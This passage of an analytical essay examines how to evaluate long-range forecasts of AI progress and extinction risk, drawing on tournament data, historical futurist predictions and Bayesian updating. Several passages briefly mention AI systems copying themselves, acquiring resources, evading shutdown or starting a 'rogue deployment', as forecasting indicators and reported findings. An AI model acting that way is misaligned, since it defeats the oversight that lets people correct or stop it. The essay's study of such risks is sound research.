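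Later evidence supports this. Prieto found that more results fell below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, results between the 10th and 50th percentiles should be four times as common as those below the 10th. A Metaculus researcher, discussing the 2023 analysis, also said that the community had been overconfident on the AI quantities it forecast worst.

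Repeated failure after feedback is also more informative than one bad year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. Making the same error for two years was a good reason to adjust their next benchmark forecasts upward. It is a weaker reason to adjust their forecasts today, because they have since sharply revised their views of AI.

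## Does accuracy over months carry over to forecasts over decades?

People with good records on questions about next year are often asked about 2050 or 2100. Nobody can score those answers yet, so researchers need indirect evidence on whether short-range skill carries over. The XPT collected short-range and long-range forecasts from the same people, partly for this purpose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records give no reason to prefer either figure.

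The Forecasting Research Institute also compared individual participants. It sorted them into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then took each group's median estimate of various risks by 2100. To see how much each median could vary by chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the group and recalculated. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

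With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could easily be due to chance. The result therefore rules out a strong link between people's scores and their views on risk. It doesn't rule out a moderate link between skill and those views, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) found in simulations that even with 100 questions, luck in the outcomes swamps differences in accuracy. Noise of this kind weakens a correlation:

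observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in XPT scores, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as 0.15.

Even a perfect measure of forecasting skill would not settle whether that skill carries over to forecasts over decades, because the comparison uses the size of people's risk estimates, not their accuracy. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 5%. Skilled forecasters all say between 4% and 6%, while unskilled forecasters range from 1% to 20%. Both groups have a median of 5%, although the skilled forecasters are much closer to the best estimate.

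Short-range questions also do little to distinguish people who expect the same short-range events. A reader of the institute's announcement cites its finding that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2030 results will show whether the same people stay ahead over eight years, though that is still much shorter than the span of a forecast to 2100.

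### Similar benchmark scores, different dates

The 2025 AI Digest survey had a similar result. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI calculated that a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate.

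People who expected AGI sooner tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how well benchmark scores measure progress toward AGI. RE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system tidy research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

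Suppose both views give a 40% chance that the best FrontierMath score will end the year between 35% and 45%. The actual score, 40.7%, is then no reason to trust one view more than the other. Testing them against each other requires a question on which they disagree, such as how much AI speeds up a real research project. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is therefore more useful here than another benchmark score.

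Skill may also fail to carry over to a different subject within the same year. Some AI Digest respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. A single revenue figure can't establish that respondents were overconfident about business in general, but their success with benchmarks didn't carry over to that question.

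### Twenty-five years of world politics

Some forecasts made decades ago can now be scored. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The study compared specialists in each subject with well-educated generalists.

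| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Brier score for always stating that share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
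| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the actual frequency of these events, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had a skill score of about 0.5 against it. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to the rest. The border specialists' skill score fell from about 0.33 at five years to 0.12 at 25, and they did no better than the generalists.

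These results are good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always futile, but much weaker evidence of how often it works. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two count twice because forecasters answered questions about them in both years. Each nuclear test also affects the results at more than one horizon. Yet the main comparison of specialists with generalists treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

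The questions may also have been easy. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports an AUC of 0.97 for the specialists and 0.89 for the generalists on 25-year forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that acquired them is higher than one for a country that did not, with ties counting as half. The follow-up suggests that most of the questions were easy or the forecasters were unusually gifted, and probably both.

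Tetlock and colleagues reply that the specialists also did better on hard cases. One of their definitions of a hard case includes only the three countries that went nuclear. This repeats the forecaster's dilemma, because anyone who gave every country a high probability would do well on those three. Their wider set, which adds Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, is a fairer test, and the specialists did better on it too.

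The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Deadline | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the specialists had the better scores. But that hardly helps anyone choose a probability for 2097, because the two groups' 100-year forecasts are almost the same. And if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score over the first two deadlines would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

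Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to longer horizons. On the extended curves, border forecasts become as bad as always saying 50% soon after the 50-year mark, while the specialists' nuclear forecasts stay better than that for a century. Three horizons are too few to support such a long extension, and always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events.

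The nuclear specialists could rely on a few durable facts, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt its survival was threatened. Long-range AI forecasters would need equally stable and informative facts. Growth in computing power is an obvious candidate, but it has been stable for a shorter time and, like a benchmark score, does not establish what AI will be able to do.

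### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past forecasting exercises, including predictions about technology, for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at 232 million, but two sources for the real figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

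The exercises also rarely included probabilities or a simple rival forecast. In most of them, forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. The studies seldom used a design that could show why one method did better than another. Muehlhauser also commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, knowing it would share several of these problems. It turned out to have others, such as treating every statement as a prediction that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts. He advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

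Muehlhauser questioned a popular claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Tetlock's earlier research had found that accuracy declined *toward* chance over that time, but the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed. In a later tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before. Muehlhauser thought this result was compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, though it can't establish one.

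### AI dates and Ray Kurzweil

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and many of the early dates had already passed. If people in different decades keep giving the same waiting time, they probably aren't basing it much on the state of the technology. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like other people's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, so the study can't show whether expertise helps.

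Armstrong also organised two gradings of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 published long lists of them for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil's supporters cite a much more favourable count, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished. It lists 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. The blogger Dan Luu judged Kurzweil's predictions far more harshly in *Futurist predictions* (2022).

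| Grading | What it covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count republished by the Lifeboat Foundation | 147 predictions | 78% correct, or 86% with "essentially correct" |
| *Assessing Kurzweil* | Predictions for 2009, graded by volunteers | About half right |
| *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) | 105 statements about 2019, graded by volunteers | More than half strongly wrong |
| Luu | Luu's own selection | 7% accurate |

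Kurzweil made the first count himself when he reviewed his predictions for 2009. Volunteers who graded predictions for the same year found far fewer successes, and Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The volunteers also found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide.

The two volunteer gradings are the most useful pair for comparing accuracy over different time spans, because Kurzweil made both sets of predictions at the same time. He did worse at 20 years than at ten, though some of his misses for 2019 may come true late. *Futurism's Track Record*, based on a reading of many old predictions, gives the impression that futurists are fairly good at judging what will become possible but often expect it too soon. That would explain how graders can disagree sharply about the same person.

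Armstrong points out that Kurzweil's predictions were not yes-or-no guesses, so getting even 30% of them right would be much better than chance. Nobody can say how much better without probabilities or a rival forecast from 1999.

### Were the futurists fine?

The same problem arises in a dispute between Luu and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he explains that he wanted thoughtful people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, and who were not famous merely because their predictions came true. Heinlein had the worst record, with about 35% correct. Karnofsky thought the writers had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might at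 any new task, but admitted there was no clear standard for "fine" or "bad".

Luu graded the futurists on Wikipedia's list whose predictions were old enough to check. He judged their overall record quite bad, and saw this as a reason to doubt current efforts to foresee problems decades ahead. The more accurate predictors had studied a subject in detail, while Kurzweil had relied on exponential trends.

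Both ways of choosing people avoid picking only the successes, but they sample different groups. People may become famous futurists by making bold claims, which would lower the hit rate on Luu's list. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, also objects that he evaluates track records in an unusual way, so the two sides disagree about standards as well as facts.

One of Heinlein's predictions shows how much wording can matter. In 1949 he wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this as wrong, but a reader of Karnofsky's post disagreed. The first person reached orbit in 1961, so Heinlein was right if he meant that people would travel in space, but wrong if he meant that ordinary passengers would.

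Karnofsky thought that the main predictions about transformative AI were probably better founded than the writers' predictions had been, but that they would deserve much more attention even if they were only equally good. A record with many misses can support that conclusion, because even a modest chance of an enormous change justifies preparing for it, but such a record doesn't justify treating any particular date as likely.

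### Inaccurate, unknown or useless?

Critics of long-range forecasts claim that they are inaccurate, that their accuracy is unknown, or that they are useless, and these claims are easy to confuse. Luu's grading supports the claim that they are inaccurate, at least for famous futurists, while Muehlhauser's review supports only the claim that their accuracy is unknown. Forecasts of unknown accuracy may still be accurate, as the nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts turned out to be once they could be scored in 2022. Inaccurate forecasts can also be useful. For example, if the milestones someone predicts always arrive ten years late, readers can correct for this by adding ten years to the predicted dates.

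*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most careful case that long-range forecasts are useless, but the case is narrow. It argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It does not object to such estimates as research, and it accepts that success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later milestones.

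Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory. Astronomers estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid by combining physics with records of thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how societies develop and control AI. That leaves the forecaster's judgment, backed by a track record. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%.

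Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that no track record could reveal who overestimates very small risks. They consider two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that the forecaster without this limit would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

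Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 110,000 questions are enough under the log score. About 1,100 are enough if all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%. Overestimates of small risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but the number rises again for smaller risks. If the second forecaster never gives a probability below 0.01%, the comparison would need about 110,000 questions even if every event were rarer than that. The questions would also have to resemble extinction from AI closely enough for the skill to carry over, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes using track records for long-range questions as an open problem.

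Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker argument when they say that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of their range because the log score punishes underestimates so heavily. The log score is a proper score, so it rewards reporting the average. Someone who finds 0.01% and 10% equally plausible should say about 5%, which is their overall probability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this incentive in a footnote.

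The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader, who pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a long-range forecast, made without a number. Governments can't avoid such judgments, because leaving AI unrestricted also requires an assumption about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't help estimate the risk.

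Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus and so had an interest in the subject, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numbers make disagreements easier to examine than words such as "negligible". She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day, which this person gives a 1% chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to ten in a million, not one. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the slip supports her point, since nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" and "more worrying".

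A consistent forecast can still be inaccurate, and how much accuracy a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a cheap safety measure is worthwhile if the risk of extinction from AI is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% are both above that threshold, so the government needn't decide which group to trust. If a costly restriction is worthwhile only above 1%, the government does have to decide, and it can't do so from the groups' short-range records. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that both medians may be far too high. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible.

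## How can a forecast be judged when its outcome is decades away or may never be observed?

When an outcome is decades away, one option is to compare a forecast with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing people with strong records into two teams that have no contact with each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error. This method doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it also suits questions that can never be settled, such as how many lives an untried policy would have saved.

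### Predicting other forecasters

If forecasters all expect the other team to study the question and answer honestly, each can best predict that team's median by giving their own best estimate of the truth. But people can also settle on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Once all three have settled on one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing their answer. Zero is no longer a safe answer if they know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling.

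Forecasters' expectations about each other can also distort the result. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of some catastrophe at 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If she cares only about the prize, she should say 1%. If she gives equal weight to the prize and the truth, she should say 3%. If everyone believes 5% but expects everyone else to say 1%, they can all report 1% and win the full prize.

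In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in New York. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

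| Group | Error in median forecasts | Error in full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring for median forecasts and slightly worse for full ranges. But the superforecasters whose answers others were trying to match were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so the truth still influenced those answers. Two teams forecasting outcomes in 2100 would lack that influence, because they could be scored only against each other's forecasts.

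The second experiment came closer to that situation. In August 2020 two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for effects in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. In a survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

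Nobody can observe what the policies would have done, but the forecasts of total deaths could be checked. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had no contact, but they drew on the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement didn't rule out a shared error.

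*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks and argues that it would be worthwhile even if it improved knowledge only one to five years ahead. That is a reasonable case for trying the method, but it is not evidence that two teams who agree about 2100 are right.

### The LEAP wording error

LEAP also uses people's judgment in place of an outcome. For one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predict what percentage of the panel will, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress. A footnote described the question in a third way, as the probability that panellists would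 choose each scenario.

A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained why it matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress really is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and she expects 49 of the 57 panellists to choose it. If progress isn't rapid, she puts that chance at 20% and expects 13 panellists to choose "rapid".

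| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 | 37% |

LEAP asked the last of these and scored it by squared error, which rewards people for stating the average they expect. (titotal gives 35% because of a small arithmetic error.) Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 13 panellists (23%).

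The error matters even more in reverse. If this expert had answered the actual question with 23%, her answer would have implied almost no chance of rapid progress, because she expects 13 of the 57 panellists to choose "rapid" even when progress is slower. The three answers match only if a forecaster expects the whole panel to vote correctly.

Nobody knows how the respondents interpreted the question. It runs to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. People who expect less progress than that have no option that fits.

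The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question's design by arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but a vote gives graders a result they can score. It also trusts the panel more than any one member, and pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted much of this and agreed that one faulty question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the survey.

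The correction fixes the description but can't recover what the experts believed about AI. A person who says that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal proposes asking for the person's own probability and, separately, for a prediction about the panel. The institute could then score the prediction about the panel without mistaking it for a belief about AI.

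### How far should an event in 2030 move a forecast for 2100?

Another approach is to find earlier events that bear on the distant outcome. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. If U is a catastrophe by 2100 and C is an event by 2030, then

P(U | C) = P(C | U) × P(U) / P(C)

Suppose a forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks the event will happen in 60% of the futures that lead to catastrophe and 20% of the others, so the event's overall probability is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%. If the event happens, her forecast of catastrophe should rise to 0.12 / 0.28 = 43%. If it doesn't, her forecast should fall to 0.08 / 0.72 = 11%.

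A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and accepts the same 60% and 20% should raise the forecast only to 0.36%. The event would triple the odds for both people, but the gap between their forecasts would grow from 20 percentage points to more than 42. An event would have to be about 200 times as likely in the catastrophic futures as in the others to bring the sceptic up to 20%.

These starting points come from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The catastrophe they forecast was human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise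 the other's arguments well, but the concerned group's median forecast fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives each group's medians for three of the strongest. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
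|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
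| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |

The most informative event for each group was a change of mind among people it already trusted. That may be sensible, since those people would probably have seen new evidence. But this indicator again substitutes judgment for an outcome, with the same risk of shared error.

The METR question produced the largest expected reduction in disagreement between the two groups. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the gap would widen from 22.7 points to 30.3 if METR found these abilities and narrow to 19.2 if it didn't. The concerned participant gave the finding a 31.5% chance and the sceptic gave it 15%. With a compromise probability of 22%, the expected gap is about one point smaller, a reduction of roughly 5%.

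Even that reduction depends on whose probability of the finding is right. If the concerned participant's 31.5% is right, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because she can't expect her own forecast to fall. The groups should converge on average only if she has overestimated that probability.

That question is still open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". This finding is relevant evidence, but it doesn't establish all three abilities in the question.

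The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* tried to find better indicators by interviewing 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about which events would change their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated each event's probability and how it would change their forecasts. Each question was valued by how much its answer would teach them on average, as a percentage of what they would learn from the final outcome. If learning is measured by log scores, the event in the Bayes example would reach about 12%.

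None of the real questions did as well. The best, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, averaged 6.3%. The questions due by 2030 were still nine times as informative, on average, as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. So popularity is a poor guide to which questions matter, although eight forecasters are too few to rank the questions precisely.

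Indicators may be weak tests of the two groups' forecasts because the groups disagree mostly about what happens later. In the adversarial collaboration, both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so evidence that AI is becoming more capable does little to show which group is right. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

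In 2030 a grader will be able to score the probabilities people gave these events. The grader can also check whether people revised their forecasts for 2100 as they said they would, though nobody will be able to score the revised forecasts themselves.

### Checking one forecast against another

A grader can find some contradictions, such as the conjunction fallacy, without waiting for the outcome. In the June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people who had given impossible answers to at least two questions, for example by putting their 25th percentile below their 5th.

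Contradictions between long-range forecasts can be hard to notice. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2035, a 50% chance that this leads to a catastrophe by 2100, and a 10% chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100. The first two answers imply that the third should be at least 20%. The same person also gives a 1% risk of AI catastrophe for each year from 2027 to 2100, which compounds to 52%. A total of 20% would require a constant yearly risk of only about 0.3%. A grader can tell that these answers can't all be right, but not which ones to change.

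Revisions have to be consistent too. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later, so someone at 20% who expects to be at 25% next year should say 25% now. This also limits how likely a large change can be. Someone who shares the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI can't give more than a 7.6% chance that their own forecast will ever reach 5%, because 7.6% of 5% is already 0.38%. The sceptics gave a 5% chance that the superforecasters' median would rise that far, which is within the limit. The concerned group's 30% exceeds the limit but isn't a contradiction, because that group thinks the superforecasters are wrong.

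To test for predictable drift, a grader should use the probability of arrival by a fixed date, because median dates can move later for good reasons. The earlier forecaster, who thought a milestone equally likely in each of the next ten years, would give it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of year five. After two years, there is a 20% chance that it has arrived, which raises that probability to 100%, and an 80% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 37.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two probabilities still average 50%.

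Revisions can also be too large. If p is the forecast probability, uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured as p(1 − p), and a consistent forecaster's squared revisions should, on average, add up to the fall in uncertainty. Someone who goes from 20% to 40% and back, twice, has squared revisions totalling 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. A forecaster starting at 20% should expect that total by the time the answer is known, but this person is still as uncertain as at the start. One such sequence can be bad luck, but a similar pattern across many unrelated questions is good evidence of overreaction.

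A careful sceptic who gives a probability of 0.12% and a careful pessimist who gives 20% can both pass all these tests, even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

A forecast can also become hard to score because people change the conditions it assumed. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. A grader therefore can't assume that the group's older dates all share one condition.

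On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The condition has failed if read literally, because Anthropic could have started sooner. But voiding every forecast over a short delay at one company would make them impossible to test. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

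A grader can usually judge a forecast that assumes no slowdown by putting an upper limit on how long any slowdowns delayed progress. Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would automate coding by the end of November 2027 if nobody slowed down, and slowdowns delayed progress by at most six weeks in total. If AI still hadn't automated coding by mid-January 2028, the grader could conclude that it would have missed the November deadline even without the slowdowns.

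| When it arrives | Verdict on the November 2027 deadline |
|---|---|
| By the end of November 2027 | Yes, since a slowdown would only have made it later |
| December 2027 to mid-January 2028 | Unclear |
| After mid-January 2028 | No, even after allowing for six weeks |

If the true delay is three days, the unclear period lasts three days. Someone other than the forecaster should estimate the delay, ideally before the deadline. A forecaster whose date is about to pass has a reason to find a long one. A government ban lasting years would leave later deadlines unscorable, but the grader could still score the forecast up to the start of the ban, treating the arrival date as censored. Counting early arrivals as hits while excusing every late one would unfairly favour people who predicted fast progress.

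Long slowdowns create another problem because they are more likely when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without a slowdown, the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, so the correct forecast for a world without a slowdown is 50%. But people slow development down in 75% of the fast futures and only 25% of the slow ones. Among the futures without a slowdown, three-quarters have slow progress, and the milestone arrives on time in only 35%. A grader who scored only those futures would wrongly conclude that the 50% forecast was too high.

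Karger and colleagues describe the same problem in pandemic policy. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths if a government mandates masks, because governments are more likely to do so in severe outbreaks.

The AI Futures Project thinks a forecast of what is technically feasible is more informative than one that also guesses how much people will slow down. That is a fair choice for studying the technology, but someone planning for what will happen needs the overall probability, which in this example is 17.5% if every slowdown pushes the milestone past the deadline. It is the only one of the three figures that a grader can score whether or not people slow down, so forecasters should publish it next to the conditional probability.

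### Warnings that prompt action

Forecasts of disaster are often meant to change what people do. If people act on a forecast, the disaster may not happen, and the forecast then looks wrong.

Suppose one person puts the risk of a disaster at 30% if nobody acts and 3% if people do, while a critic puts it at 2% without action and 1% with it. People act, and no disaster happens. The two should be compared on their forecasts for the case that occurred, in which the critic gave a 99% chance of no disaster and the first person gave 97%. A reader who trusted both equally beforehand should now give the critic only a 50.5% chance of being the better forecaster. Comparing their forecasts for the case without action (98% against 70%) would wrongly make the outcome seem 1.4 times as likely under the critic's forecast.

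If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, its absence is almost no evidence about whether the warning was right or the action worked. The steps that were predicted to lead to the disaster provide better evidence. For example, if the warning was that AI systems would learn to evade shutdown and then cause harm, tests can show whether they learned to evade it, even if a company stops them before they cause harm. Companies or countries that ignored the warning also provide a comparison, though they may differ in other ways.

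A forecast conditional on a warning event combines what the event reveals about the risk with how people might respond to it. *Conditional Trees* reports that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI caused a serious incident first. Such an incident would be a sign that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. The experts' figures measure the net effect, so they don't show that public alarm would increase the risk.

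People's response to a risk can also lead forecasters to lower their estimates of it, even if the earlier estimates were reasonable. Six of the 11 concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration lowered theirs, and three of those six cited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. That attention counts against their earlier estimates only if they could have foreseen it and failed to allow for it.

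People who issue warnings can make it possible to score them by stating three probabilities in advance: the risk if people act, the risk if they don't, and the chance that they will act. A grader can then score the chance of action and the risk for whichever case occurs. Someone who gave only a 30% risk, and says after a decade without the event that the warning worked, should get no credit for that explanation.
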